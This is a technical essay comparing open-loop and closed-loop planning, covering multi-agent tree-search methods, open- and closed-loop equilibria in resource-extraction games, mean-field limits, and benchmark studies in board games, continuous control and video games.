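Agents can also agree on a poor plan. Suppose two robots have five actions each, one of which is to push a heavy crate. If both push, they earn 10. If neither pushes, they earn 5, and if only one pushes, they earn nothing. With a teammate that chooses at random, pushing earns 10 × 1/5 = 2 on average, and any other action earns 5 × 4/5 = 4. Both robots therefore stop pushing and earn 5 instead of 10.

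Once the robots have settled on not pushing, the reward falls from 5 to 0 if one of them tries pushing alone. More simulations only add evidence that pushing alone is worse. Inserting a key and then turning it poses the same problem, except that those two actions belong to different time steps instead of different agents. A central planner also has this problem if it keeps separate statistics for each agent.

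### Adding a learned value function

Phan and colleagues also tried to make DOOLP look further ahead. Their factory was a 5 × 5 grid of machines, and each agent had to take an item to four of them. An agent could move in four directions, join the queue at its current machine, or do nothing. Each machine failed 10% of the time.

In this factory, an agent that plans two steps ahead can reach only about a fifth of the machines in simulation. An agent that plans six steps ahead can reach almost all of them, but the number of joint plans for eight agents grows from 6¹⁶, about 3 × 10¹², to 6⁴⁸, about 2 × 10³⁷. Longer plans also take more simulator calls, so with 384 calls an agent can simulate 192 two-step plans but only 64 six-step plans.

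Their method, EVADE, keeps the plans short and adds an estimate of what will happen afterwards:

value of a plan = simulated return over h steps + γʰ × V(state after h steps)

V is a neural network that estimates the future return from a state. After each real step, the method trains V to bring its estimate for the previous state closer to the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. All agents share this network, so it reflects the whole team's experience.

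The table shows the average share of items that the agents completed within 50 steps. All plans were four steps long. The central planner, DICE, also kept separate bandits for each agent, but it updated all of them after each simulation. The results with V are averages over 100 runs, taken at the end of 300 training episodes.

| Agents | Planner | Without V, 512 calls | With V, 192 calls | With V, 512 calls |
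|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | DICE | 62.5% | 86.8% | 91.8% |
| 4 | DOOLP | 63.7% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| 8 | DICE | 55.2% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| 8 | DOOLP | 53.9% | 65.8% | 73.0% |

The planners did better with V and 192 simulator calls than with 512 calls and no V. In a separate test with eight agents and V, planning two steps ahead overtook planning four or six steps ahead after about 100 episodes. Phan and colleagues attribute the poor results of longer plans to having many more possible joint plans and fewer simulations.

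V also accounts for some of the value of feedback. It is trained on a team that observes the state and replans at every step, so its estimates include the benefit of responding to events after the plan ends. A shorter plan leaves out less of the value of feedback because it fixes fewer actions in advance. But V doesn't solve the crate problem if the reward for pushing arrives before the plan ends, because the agents still choose their actions separately.

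The improvement depends on enough experience to train V, so EVADE suits teams that perform similar tasks many times. Phan and colleagues did not include a closed-loop planner because they expected existing ones to scale poorly in this factory.

### Tree search without listing joint actions

Two more recent methods build a tree of states without listing joint actions. Both use neural networks to predict the next state, the reward and the future return.

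*MALinZero* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2025) assumes that the return from a joint action is roughly a sum of separate values, one for each agent's action. Eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million joint actions, but the search has to learn only 8 × 10 = 80 values. Each simulation provides information about eight of them.

The search then gives each joint action a score:

score = sum of the agents' estimated values + β × uncertainty

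The uncertainty is high for combinations that differ from those tried so far, and β sets how strongly to favour exploration. Each agent could choose the action it values most highly if there were no uncertainty term, but the term makes the highest-scoring combination hard to find, so Tang and colleagues propose an approximation method.

Each node of the tree starts with a few sampled joint actions. On later visits, the search adds joint actions with high scores, up to a fixed limit. It also penalizes underestimates of a return more than overestimates, to reduce the chance of missing good joint actions. If returns are sums of separate values, the total regret after T choices grows at most in proportion to nd√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of depending on dⁿ.

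But a sum cannot describe the corridor. Both robots keeping left and both keeping right should each be worth 10, so the four separate values would have to add up to 20. The two combinations in which the robots block each other use the same four values but are worth 0, so the values would also have to add up to 0. If the search tries all four combinations equally often, the best fit gives each of them a value of 5. Giving more weight to underestimates raises that value to about 5.7 but still doesn't separate the good combinations from the bad ones.

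*NonZero* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for improvements that require two agents to change their actions together. Each node keeps a small set of joint actions, and the search proposes new ones by changing one or two agents' actions. With eight agents and ten actions each, there are 72 ways to change one agent's action from a given joint action, and 2,268 ways to change two.

For a two-agent change, NonZero calculates how much the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

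interaction = value(both change) − value(only A changes) − value(only B changes) + value(neither changes)

In the crate problem, when neither robot is pushing at the start, the interaction is 10 − 0 − 0 + 5 = 15. Each robot loses 5 by pushing alone, so the total gain from pushing together is −5 − 5 + 15 = 5. A search that considers only one-agent changes would miss this gain.

The formula the method uses to predict these values may be too simple. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the formula combines one value per agent into a score, then applies asinh, an increasing function. If the score is a plain sum, the formula cannot represent the crate problem. For one robot pushing alone to score lower than neither pushing, each robot's value for pushing must be lower than its value for not pushing, so both robots pushing would score lower still. The neural network that predicts rewards doesn't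 have this limit, so a planner could use it to score pairs directly.

NonZero searches for a joint action that no change by one or two agents would improve by much. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the number of choices that miss this target grows at most in proportion to about T^(3/4), where T is the total number of choices. With 16 times as many choices, the limit on misses is therefore about eight times as high. But if three robots must push a crate together and none is pushing yet, changing the actions of only one or two earns nothing, so the search can miss the best plan.

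### How well these methods worked

The MALinZero and NonZero experiments included simple games in which all the agents choose an action at the same time and receive a shared reward. The table shows average scores for eight agents with ten actions each. MAZero, the strongest of the earlier methods in these games, uses tree search but relies on sampling to find good joint actions.

| Reward | Training steps | MAZero | MALinZero | NonZero |
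|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over agents | 1,000 | 618.8 | 637.1 | 641.3 |
| Sum over agents | 2,000 | 692.7 | 705.2 | 712.4 |
| Sum plus noise | 1,000 | 615.2 | 630.1 | 637.2 |
| Sum plus noise | 2,000 | 672.3 | 693.4 | 697.1 |

MALinZero scored 2% to 3% higher than MAZero, and NonZero scored 3% to 4% higher. The NonZero paper reports a gain of about 14%, but that figure matches its comparison with QMIX, a weaker method that learns without tree search. MALinZero and NonZero come from separate papers that report identical scores for the earlier methods. The differences between MALinZero's and NonZero's scores are small compared with the spread of about 16 points in each method's scores.

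Both papers call the games with noise "non-linear", but the reward is still a sum over agents plus random noise. These games were not designed to reward coordination, so they suit MALinZero's assumption and are a weak test of whether NonZero can solve problems like the crate. Removing NonZero's calculation of interactions lowered its scores in two of these games, but that doesn't show the calculation finds coordinated actions.

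The researchers also tested both methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. MALinZero won more than 95% of battles on all three maps, and NonZero won more than 96%. Both needed 50% to 70% fewer training steps than MAZero. On a harder version with random starting positions and mixed unit types, each method roughly doubled the win rates of earlier methods on at least two of the three maps. These battles involve real interactions between agents, so they provide better evidence than the simple games, although each result comes from only three training runs. Neither paper tested an open-loop planner such as DOOLP.

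### Which kind of growth each method reduces

| Method | How it handles joint actions | How it handles joint outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop search over team plans | Treats each combination separately | Averages over them |
| DOOLP, with or without V | Keeps separate statistics for each agent | Averages over them |
| Counting agents | Counts how many take each action | Branches on one agent's observations |
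| MALinZero | Learns a value for each agent's action | Predicts one next state |
| NonZero | Tries changes by one or two agents | Predicts one next state |

MALinZero and NonZero reduce the tree growth caused by joint actions, but they don't plan a response to every joint outcome. Their networks predict a single next state for each joint action, so each node in the tree corresponds to one sequence of joint actions, just as in an open-loop tree. The agents respond to real outcomes when they replan, and the learned value estimates can include the benefit of doing so. But the search cannot plan different actions depending on whether a machine works or fails.

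A team planner therefore has to choose separately how to search joint actions and how much feedback to include. In Belzner and Gabor's factory, joint actions account for nearly all the growth, so factoring them matters far more than leaving out feedback. If each agent has few actions but many possible outcomes, open-loop search saves more.

An open-loop planner can also change two agents' actions at once, as NonZero does. The eight-item factory has 28 pairs of agents and, for each pair, 16 ways to change both first actions, which makes 448 changes to test. Simulating each one several times, then testing the best again in new simulations, could reveal a better joint action that the separate searches missed.

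## When other agents respond to what they see

Agents that share a reward have no reason to mislead one another. Agents with their own aims, such as fishing crews on the same lake, each choose what is best for themselves and may react to what the others have done, so a planner has to predict how the others will respond to its actions.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel (2013), in *Open and Closed Loop Nash Equilibria in Games with a Continuum*, follows the dynamic game theory of Başar and Olsder in separating two kinds:

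- Open-loop equilibrium: each player's action sequence is the best response to the other players' sequences.
- Closed-loop or feedback equilibrium: each player's rule for choosing actions from the current state is the best response to the other players' rules.

A single planner gains nothing from feedback when it knows the starting state and nothing is random. With several players, open-loop and closed-loop equilibria can differ even under these conditions, because closed-loop players follow rules that choose actions based on the state. In that case, a player's action today changes the state the others will see, and so changes their behaviour. It has no such effect in an open-loop equilibrium, where the others follow fixed sequences of actions.

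### Boats on a lake

Suppose n boats share a lake for two seasons. In the first season, a boat with catch a earns a − a²/2, where the second term is the cost of fishing. The stock per boat starts at 2 and falls to y = 2 − A, where A is the average catch. In the second season, a boat with effort b earns b(y − B) − b²/2, where B is the average effort. The same effort therefore earns less when fewer fish are left or when the other boats fish harder.

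If every boat does what is best for itself in the second season, each chooses b = ny/(2n + 1). In the first season, one more unit of catch lowers y by 1/n, which costs the boat b/n later. The conditions for the best first-season catch are:

- Open-loop: 1 − a = b/n
- Closed-loop: 1 − a = b/n − b(n − 1)/(n(2n + 1))

The extra term comes from the other boats' reactions. When they see a smaller stock, each cuts its effort by 1/(2n + 1) for every extra unit caught. The lake is then less crowded, which makes up for part of the loss and makes overfishing more attractive. For large n, the extra term is about b/(2n).

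| Boats | Open-loop catch | Closed-loop catch | Extra term | Open-loop return | Closed-loop return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.810 | 0.048 | 0.719 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.972 | 0.021 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| 100 | 0.9950 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.6275 | 0.6269 |

With 100 boats, the choice between the two equilibria hardly matters. Both are bad for the boats, which would earn 0.75 each if they all agreed to catch 0.5 in the first season and put in an effort of 0.5 in the second.

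With two boats, one boat's reaction can change which action is better for the other. If one boat raises its first catch from the open-loop equilibrium level of 0.75 to 0.85 and the other keeps to its planned effort of 0.5, the first boat's total return falls by 0.0044. If the other boat instead sees the smaller stock and cuts its effort to 0.48, the first boat gains 0.0004.

Replanning therefore changes the game, because a boat that searches over fixed sequences but replans each season reacts to the stock, and a rival that knows this can exploit it. To measure the effect, a planner can simulate a change to its own first action, once with the others' sequences held fixed and once with the others replanning, and compare the returns.

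### When feedback makes everyone worse off

For a single planner, the value of feedback is never negative. But on the lake, both boats do worse in the closed-loop equilibrium than in the open-loop one, because each faces a rival that also reacts.

The loss can be much larger. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) studies a "fish war" between two fishers, a model Levhari and Mirman introduced in 1980. Each fisher's payoff in a period is the logarithm of its catch, and a stock of x left after fishing grows to x^α by the next period. With α = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, each fisher takes 27.5% of the stock per period in the open-loop equilibrium, and the stock settles at 0.45. In the feedback equilibrium, each takes 35.5% and the stock settles at 0.29.

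In this model, the open-loop equilibrium is also the best outcome the two fishers could agree on. When the rival's catches are fixed, a fisher can later catch all the fish it leaves in the water, along with their offspring, so it saves as carefully as a sole owner would. With feedback, the rival takes part of whatever the fisher saves. In the lake game, the open-loop equilibrium is not the best joint outcome, because a boat that spares fish raises every boat's return but is the only one to give up catch. Amir and Nannerup also exclude cases where the fishers affect each other through market prices.

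Feedback can determine whether the fish survive. Suppose the remaining stock grows by 15% each period instead. With the same discount factor, the stock rises by 3.5% per period under open-loop fishing and shrinks by about 6% under feedback. *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* describes a similar effect in certain games, where players with feedback act like less patient open-loop players, with a higher discount rate. In the fish war with proportional growth, feedback fishers with a discount factor of 0.9 deplete the stock as fast as open-loop fishers with a factor of 0.82.

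### Threats and punishment

Feedback can also support cooperation, because it lets players threaten to respond to what they observe, as in "if you overfish, so will I." A fixed sequence of actions cannot include such a threat. Players also need to remember what happened, because a rule that depends only on the current stock treats every low stock the same way, whether or not a rival broke an agreement.

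Amir and Nannerup draw on work by Cave, in which both fishers take the cooperative share until one takes more, and then play the feedback equilibrium forever. In the model with α = 0.5, this threat deters cheating when the discount factor is 0.9. When it is 0.1, the fishers care so little about the future that they gain by cheating. Outcomes can therefore be best when players have either the least information or the most, and are worst in between, when players see the stock but don't use its history.

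Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could require each fisher to submit a full catch plan in advance and penalise departures from it. In a deterministic game, no fisher can gain by reacting to changes in the fish stock while the others keep to fixed plans, so none has a reason to break their plan. The suggestion depends on the stock growing predictably. If a disease killed half the fish, binding plans would keep the fishers from adapting.

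### When many players make reactions negligible

Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, first published in 1988, investigated when the two kinds of equilibrium come together as each player becomes small. They studied games with two stages in which all players move at once. As the number of players grows, closed-loop equilibria converge to open-loop equilibria under two main conditions:

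- Anonymity: players observe only the total or average action, not who did what.
- Continuity: second-stage behaviour changes smoothly with the first-stage outcome, so a tiny change in the average cannot cause a large reaction.

The lake game meets both. The converse, that every open-loop equilibrium has closed-loop equilibria approaching it, needs much stricter conditions.

A small change to the lake shows why continuity matters. Suppose the second season has two equilibria, a calm season worth 1 to every boat and a free-for-all worth 0. The boats have a calm season only if the average first-season catch was at most 0.5. If everyone catches exactly 0.5, a boat that catches 1 instead gains 0.125 in the first season but pushes the average above 0.5 and loses 1 in the second. This loss deters overfishing even with a million boats. In an open-loop equilibrium, the second season is already fixed,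 so every boat catches 1.

Measurement noise weakens the threat, especially when there are many boats. Suppose the boats measure the average catch with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1. With 100 boats, one boat that raises its catch from 0.5 to 1 makes a free-for-all only 2 percentage points more likely. Its expected loss is 0.02, so it still gains by overfishing. With two boats, the same increase makes a free-for-all about 49 points more likely, which is enough to deter overfishing.

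Anonymity matters for a similar reason. If the boats can see each catch exactly, they can start a free-for-all whenever any single boat exceeds 0.5, however many boats there are. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel cites a counterexample of this kind by Fudenberg and Levine, in which players observe the past actions of an entire continuum of players. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) considers one large player facing many small ones that it can tell apart. If the large player observes their actions with noise and has a limited number of actions, it can single out a few of them for punishment, but it cannot give most of them a strong reason to worry about its reaction.

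Payoffs can also become too steep. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel solves a shared-resource game with two periods in which players earn the logarithm of their catch in each period, and then the logarithm of the stock that remains. With a discount rate of 5%, the formulas give these first-period catches as a share of the available stock:

| Players | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 52% |
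| 100 | 51% | 98% |

The gap grows with the number of players. One player's extra catch lowers the final stock by an amount proportional to 1/n, but in the open-loop equilibrium the final stock is only about 1/(2n) of what it would be without fishing. The logarithm is so steep at that level that the loss never becomes negligible. With feedback, players expect the others to cut their later catches if the stock falls, so they worry less about using it up. In the lake game, by contrast, the slopes of the payoffs stay bounded, so the 1/n calculation holds.

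Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel also proves that open-loop and closed-loop equilibria are equivalent in a broad class of deterministic games with a continuum of players, where no single player affects the total. Her logarithmic example shows that large finite games need not approach this limit, so it is worth calculating the size of the reaction before assuming that a large number of players makes it negligible.

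### Private noise and shared noise

The results so far concern games in which the only randomness is observation error. A mean-field game models a very large population in which each player responds to the distribution of the others' states instead of to each player individually. Whether the planner can forecast that distribution depends on the kind of noise.

Suppose each boat's catch varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The average over 100 boats then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and over 10,000 boats 0.01. But if a storm adds a shared disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of at least 0.5 however many boats there are, so the planner still has to respond to the storm. If each of five seasons is either stormy or calm, there are 32 possible sequences, and the planner needs up to 32 forecasts of the fleet instead of one. That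 is far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ joint outcomes of 100 boats that can each succeed or fail in a single season.

Most of this literature uses "open-loop" more loosely. A player's open-loop strategy may respond to random events, but not to another player's deviation from its own strategy. These results therefore show when a planner can ignore how others react to its choices, but not when it can ignore random events.

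*On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game* (Lacker, 2018) proves that as the number of players grows, closed-loop equilibria can converge only to the same kind of mean-field equilibrium as open-loop ones. Earlier proofs for the closed-loop case required a unique limiting equilibrium, while Lacker's allows several. It does not show that a given open-loop equilibrium and a given closed-loop one will converge to the same limit. *Large population games with interactions through controls and common noise* (2021) studies the same question when the same noise affects all players and they also react to the distribution of one another's actions.

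*Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk* (2013) gives an exactly solvable example in which N banks borrow and lend, and each is penalised for having reserves far from the average. The open-loop and closed-loop equations for how strongly a bank moves towards the average differ in a single factor, which is 1 − 1/N in the open-loop case and 1 − 1/N² in the closed-loop case. These factors are 0.5 and 0.75 for two banks, and 0.99 and 0.9999 for 100. Both approach 1 as N grows.

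*Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games* (Cohen and Jian, 2026) directly bounds the gap between the open-loop and closed-loop equilibria for a finite number of players, N. When each player's cost is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's state, the two equilibria produce exactly the same behaviour. The paper then allows costs that link the players' states, with a strength of at most ε. For large enough N and weak enough links, the mean-square difference between the equilibria is at most K × N³ × ε², where K does not depend on N. If ε shrinks like 1/N², the bound shrinks like 1/N.

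That condition is hard to meet. If each player's cost is its squared distance from the average, ε shrinks no faster than 1/√N, and the bound would grow like N² instead of shrinking. The bank example has costs of this type and its equilibria still converge, so the bound can be far too loose.

Even in a huge population, a player's own noise matters to that player. A boat whose engine fails needs a new plan, although the fleet's average hardly changes. In the scalar noise system with a = 1, feedback on a player's own state reduces its expected loss by 45 over ten steps, whether the player is alone or one of a million.

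A planner can keep feedback on its own state and use a forecast of the other players instead of tracking them. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (2010) analyses the case where each player assumes that the distribution of the others' states stays at its long-run average. With 100 players and ten possible states each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 4 × 10¹² if only the number of players in each state matters. A player that relies on the long-run average plans over only its own ten states. For the approximation proof to hold, players in extremely high states must contribute little to the total, because a few giant firms could otherwise dominate a market with thousands of small ones.

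### Two players who chase each other

With two players, neither is negligible, and some games have no open-loop equilibrium. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel gives the example of a chase around a pond. If the person fleeing commits to a route, the pursuer can plan to meet them on it, but the person fleeing would then prefer a different route, so no pair of fixed routes is stable. With feedback, if both run at the same speed, the person fleeing can watch the pursuer and stay on the opposite side of the pond.

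*Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games* tests an open-loop planner in a similar setting. Two spaceships move at the same time, and a ship wins by getting within a certain range behind its opponent. If neither ship wins within 2,000 time steps, the match is a draw. The planner has 10 milliseconds for each decision and uses rolling-horizon evolution. It keeps two populations of ten action sequences, one for itself and one for the opponent, and each sequence is ten steps long. In each round, it simulates each of its own sequences against three drawn at random from the opponent's population, ranks both populations by average score, and breeds the next round from the best two in each.

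Coevolution prepares the planner for a competent opponent. The experiment compared it with a plain evolutionary planner and an open-loop tree search, both of which assumed the opponent played at random. The table shows points from 100 matches against each opponent, with half a point for a draw. The average also includes results against a ship that moved in circles, which all three planners beat every time.

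| Planner | Against random play | Against one-step lookahead | Against each of the other two planners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coevolution | 93.5 | 87 | 50 | 76.1 |
| Plain evolution | 92.5 | 58 | 50 | 70.1 |
| Open-loop tree search | 91 | 50.5 | 50 | 68.3 |

Coevolution had the highest average almost entirely because it did better against one-step lookahead, which considers every pair of actions for the next step only. It had no advantage in direct matches with the other two planners. Scores of exactly 50 are what a long series of draws would produce, so this game may not separate strong planners well. Liu, Pérez-Liébana and Lucas, who designed the method, chose its settings arbitrarily and expected a tree search with a better model of the opponent to improve on the one they tested. They did not include a closed-loop planner. They found that both evolutionary planners got worse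 when each chosen action had to last for several time steps.

Within each simulation, the opponent's sequence stays fixed, so the simulated opponent never reacts when the planner's ship turns. The planner can learn that a manoeuvre works against several likely sequences, but not that an opponent would anticipate it and respond. It also ranks its own sequences by their average score, which understates the danger from a rare but strong reply. If two of the opponent's ten sequences contain such a reply, three random draws miss both 51% of the time.

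## Testing the choice against closed-loop planners

Many of the experiments described so far compared open-loop planners only with each other, so they cannot show whether a closed-loop search would have done better. A few studies have compared the two. Their agents replan before every action with either kind of search, so the tests measure the effect of leaving feedback out of the search, not the effect of carrying out a plan without observing the results.

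### What makes a comparison fair

Both planners should get the same budget, measured in either computing time or simulator calls. In the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), where one program has to play many different games, an agent has 40 milliseconds to choose each move. Perez-Liebana and Gaina explain in *Planning in GVGAI* that researchers who use several machines sometimes limit simulator calls instead, so that machine speed doesn't affect the result.

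*Analysis of Vanilla Rolling Horizon Evolution Parameters in General Video Game Playing* sets the limit at 480 calls per move, the average number that open-loop tree search makes in 40 milliseconds. A planner that does less work between calls could make more of them in that time, so a limit on calls hides its advantage. A time limit accounts for this work, but it also favors planners with more efficient code. Testing with both limits shows whether the result depends on which limit is used.

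Which planner is better can also depend on the simulation budget, so testing at one budget is not enough to compare them. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 equally likely states, and the same one of four next actions is best in 900 of them. If the planner simulates this action 4,000 times, an open-loop tree can try each next action about 1,000 times and find the one that is usually best. A closed-loop tree has only about four simulations for each state, so it can easily choose the wrong action because of noise. With four million simulations, the closed-loop tree has enough data to choose correctly in every state, including the 100 where a different action is best.

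Both planners need equally careful tuning. Perez-Liebana and Gaina point out that the best exploration constant for UCB1 may vary from game to game. The horizon needs tuning too. Researchers should then test the chosen settings in new trials, because the settings that did best during tuning probably did so partly by luck.

If the search stops before the end of the task, both planners should use the same method to evaluate the states they reach. Otherwise, a test of feedback may mostly measure the quality of an evaluation function. Memory use should be reported in bytes, because different planners' nodes can differ greatly in size.

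Comparing the planners with a simple baseline shows whether they are any good. *Analysis of Vanilla Rolling Horizon Evolution Parameters* compares open-loop tree search with random search on 20 video games. Random search simulates 24 random action sequences and takes the first action of the best one. With 480 simulator calls per move, it won 46.6% of games and tree search won 41.5%. Random search looked 20 steps ahead and tree search only ten, which may explain some of the difference. If a closed-loop planner beat this tree search, it might be because the tree search was weak rather than because it lacked feedback.

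The number of trials limits how small a difference a test can detect. If each planner plays 100 games and wins about half, their win rates have to differ by about 14 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 1,800 games each, about 3 points is enough.

### Eight board games

Open-loop search did clearly worse in the largest recent comparison. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) tested planners on eight two-player games in which both players see the whole position but dice or random draws affect what happens next.

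For each game, the researchers trained 30 neural networks to evaluate positions, spending ten days on each. Every planner then played against Expectiminimax, a classic closed-loop search that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and averages over every chance outcome. Each of the planner's 30 networks played each of the opponent's 30 twice, with each side moving first once, so every planner played 1,800 matches per game.

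The table shows wins minus losses as a percentage of matches, averaged over the eight games. A score of 0 means the planner and its opponent were evenly matched.

| Planner | 10 seconds per move | 1 second per move |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded Expectiminimax, best version | 6.77 | 4.69 |
| Closed-loop tree search with trained networks | −7.24 | −11.09 |
| Open-loop tree search with trained networks | −19.3 | −24.47 |
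| Closed-loop tree search with random rollouts | −55.73 | −70.22 |

The second and third rows give the most direct comparison, because both planners use the same networks and basic search. Leaving out feedback lowered the score by 12 points at 10 seconds and 13 points at 1 second. If a draw counts as half a win, 12 points is the difference between winning 46% and 40% of matches.

The networks made a much larger difference. Replacing them with random rollouts lowered the closed-loop score by 48 points at 10 seconds and 59 points at 1 second. An experiment that gave only one planner a trained network would therefore be a poor test of the effect of feedback.

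A badly tuned closed-loop planner would also have lost to a well-tuned open-loop one. With one exploration constant for all eight games and 10 seconds per move, the closed-loop search scored between −29.4 and −8.6, depending on the constant, and the open-loop search scored between −38.7 and −25.9. In the tile-laying game Azul, dividing the constant by 64 raised the closed-loop score from −83 to 24.

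Cohen-Solal and Cazenave avoided this problem by choosing the best constant for each planner in each game and then running the matches again. This reduced the gap between the two searches from 17 points to 12. The new matches also show why new trials matter, because the closed-loop search's best tuning results averaged −5.4 across the games, but it scored only −7.2 when it played again with the same constants.

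Unbounded Expectiminimax, a closed-loop method introduced by Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, outperformed ordinary closed-loop tree search and finished 26 to 29 points ahead of open-loop search. It samples one chance outcome each time it passes through the tree, so it doesn't have to expand them all at once. But it stores the outcomes separately and weights them by their known probabilities, which a planner with only a generative model would not have. Part of its lead comes from a rule for identifying positions whose result is already certain.

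### Where feedback mattered most

The averages hide large differences between games. The next table also shows how much of each game's branching comes from chance. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave calculate this by comparing the logarithm of the number of chance outcomes with the logarithm of the number of moves.

| Game | Branching from chance | Closed-loop, 10 s | Open-loop, 10 s | Closed-loop, 1 s | Open-loop, 1 s |
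|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azul | 52% | 20 | 15 | −20 | −19 |
| Backgammon | 52% | −10 | −26 | −20 | −26 |
| Can't Stop | 71% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| EinStein würfelt nicht! | 63% | 2 | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| Kingdomino | 45% | −6 | −23 | −5 | −18 |
| Mighty Duel Kingdomino | 48% | −1 | −17 | −3 | −12 |
| Martian Dice | 86% | −2 | −21 | −1 | −38 |
| Shogun | 28% | −62 | −82 | −40 | −81 |

Each score has a margin of error of up to 4 points, so differences of about 6 or less could be due to chance. At 10 seconds, open-loop search did clearly worse in five games and about equally well in Azul, EinStein würfelt nicht! and Can't Stop. It was not clearly better in any game at either time limit.

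Open-loop search had its largest losses in Martian Dice, the game with the most chance, and Shogun, the game with the least. If outcome branching were the main difficulty, open-loop search should have done best in the games with the most chance. In Shogun, each piece has a number that sets how far it can move, and the number changes at random after every move. Few outcomes are possible, but the best next move can depend heavily on which one occurs. In the nine-state problem, two outcomes were also enough to make feedback worth 10 points.

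Can't Stop seems to be an exception. Feedback ought to matter in this game because the player decides after each roll whether to stop or risk losing the turn's progress. But at 10 seconds every planner in the study, even the one without a trained network, scored between −7 and 7, so the game may be a poor test of differences between planners.

### Possible reasons for the loss

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave did not test why open-loop search did worse, so the explanations below are inferences from how the planners work.

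Board positions are easy to recognise when they recur, and players can often reach the same position by making two moves in either order. All the planners in the study had access to a transposition table, which stores each position once so that different routes to it can share results. This suits closed-loop nodes well, but an open-loop node merges many positions, so it has no single entry to share. The closed-loop tree may therefore have been much smaller than the count of (AB)^h leaves suggests.

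The trained networks may also have reduced the benefit of merging states. A random rollout is a noisy estimate, so a planner needs many of them, and merging states gives each open-loop node more. A network always gives the same value for the same position, so a closed-loop node has a useful estimate after one visit. The values at an open-loop node still vary, because each visit may reach a different position. The study did not test an open-loop search with random rollouts, which would have helped to check this explanation.

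In a two-player game, merging positions also prevents the search from giving the simulated opponent a different reply to each roll, except when some moves are illegal. The search may then miss a reply that is strong only after certain rolls.

Outcome branching seemed to hurt closed-loop search somewhat when time was short. A version that expands every chance outcome at once scored −8.5 at 10 seconds, close to the ordinary version, but −16.5 at 1 second, more than 5 points lower than the ordinary version. It evaluates positions slightly differently, which could explain some of that difference. It still beat open-loop search by 8 points.

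Open-loop search should need fewer simulations, so its disadvantage should shrink when there is less time. The disadvantage did shrink in Backgammon and both versions of Kingdomino, but it roughly doubled in Martian Dice and Shogun. The opponent also had less time in the shorter matches, so the scores at the two time limits are not strictly comparable. Even 1 second is 25 times as long as a GVGAI agent has for each move.

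### Continuous control

Earlier studies were more favourable to open-loop search. In slides from 2012, Weinstein and Littman compared HOLOP, their open-loop planner for continuous actions, with UCT, the standard closed-loop tree search. They tested both planners on two tasks, accelerating an object so that it came to rest at a target and balancing an inverted pendulum.

UCT needs discrete states and actions, so Weinstein and Littman divided the continuous ranges into grids. They tried 49 combinations of grid sizes, and HOLOP earned more reward than UCT did with any of them. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant.

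A coarse grid treats different states as the same, while a fine grid leaves few simulations for each cell. The experiment therefore tested ways of handling continuous numbers as well as the effect of feedback. Weinstein and Littman warned that open-loop planners can perform poorly in some noisy problems, although their own tests had not shown this.

In 2013, Weinstein and Littman reported that open-loop cross-entropy search made near-optimal decisions in a small problem and got simulated humanoids to walk effectively. These results show that open-loop search with replanning can handle complicated movement, but good performance alone doesn't rule out that feedback in the search would help.

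HOLOP did less well against a closed-loop planner designed for continuous states. *Optimistic Planning for the Near-Optimal Control of General Nonlinear Systems* (Buşoniu and Tamás, 2014) replaces the infinitely many possible results of each action with five representative ones, called sigma points, which have the same mean and spread as the original distribution. The planner then builds a tree with a separate response to each point.

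They tested it on two simulated systems:

- A motor had to turn its shaft to a target angle and hold it there. With larger budgets, the sigma-point planner earned more than HOLOP.
- A pendulum had to swing up from hanging and then balance. The sigma-point planner did better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant at the smallest and largest budgets, 500 and 15,000 simulated transitions per decision.

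The comparison favored HOLOP in one respect, because Buşoniu and Tamás tried several horizons for it at each budget and reported the best result. HOLOP also took more computation than the other planners in their software, so its results would probably have been worse if every planner had been given the same computing time.

However, a third planner makes these results hard to interpret. It used certainty-equivalent control and so ignored the noise, yet it did as well as the sigma-point planner on the motor and better than every other planner on the pendulum. Its search, like HOLOP's, had no feedback, so the lack of feedback cannot by itself explain why HOLOP did worse.

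A more likely reason is that HOLOP searched the full range of voltages, while the other planners chose from three. With three voltages and ten steps, there are only 59,049 possible sequences, whereas HOLOP had to search a continuous ten-dimensional space. Buşoniu and Tamás could have checked this by testing an open-loop planner that accounts for noise and chooses from the same three voltages.

### Video games with little time to think

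*Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games* notes that an open-loop planner called OLETS won the first GVGAI competition in 2014. The following year, Perez Liebana and colleagues developed three open-loop methods on 29 games and then tested them on ten unseen games. Their general rule for evaluating game states worked well with all three methods, and rolling-horizon evolution ranked highest among the evolutionary methods on the unseen games.

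These games have features that should suit open-loop search. An agent chooses from at most five actions, has time for only a few hundred simulator calls, and may face many moving objects. When many objects behave randomly, a closed-loop tree would rarely reach exactly the same state twice.

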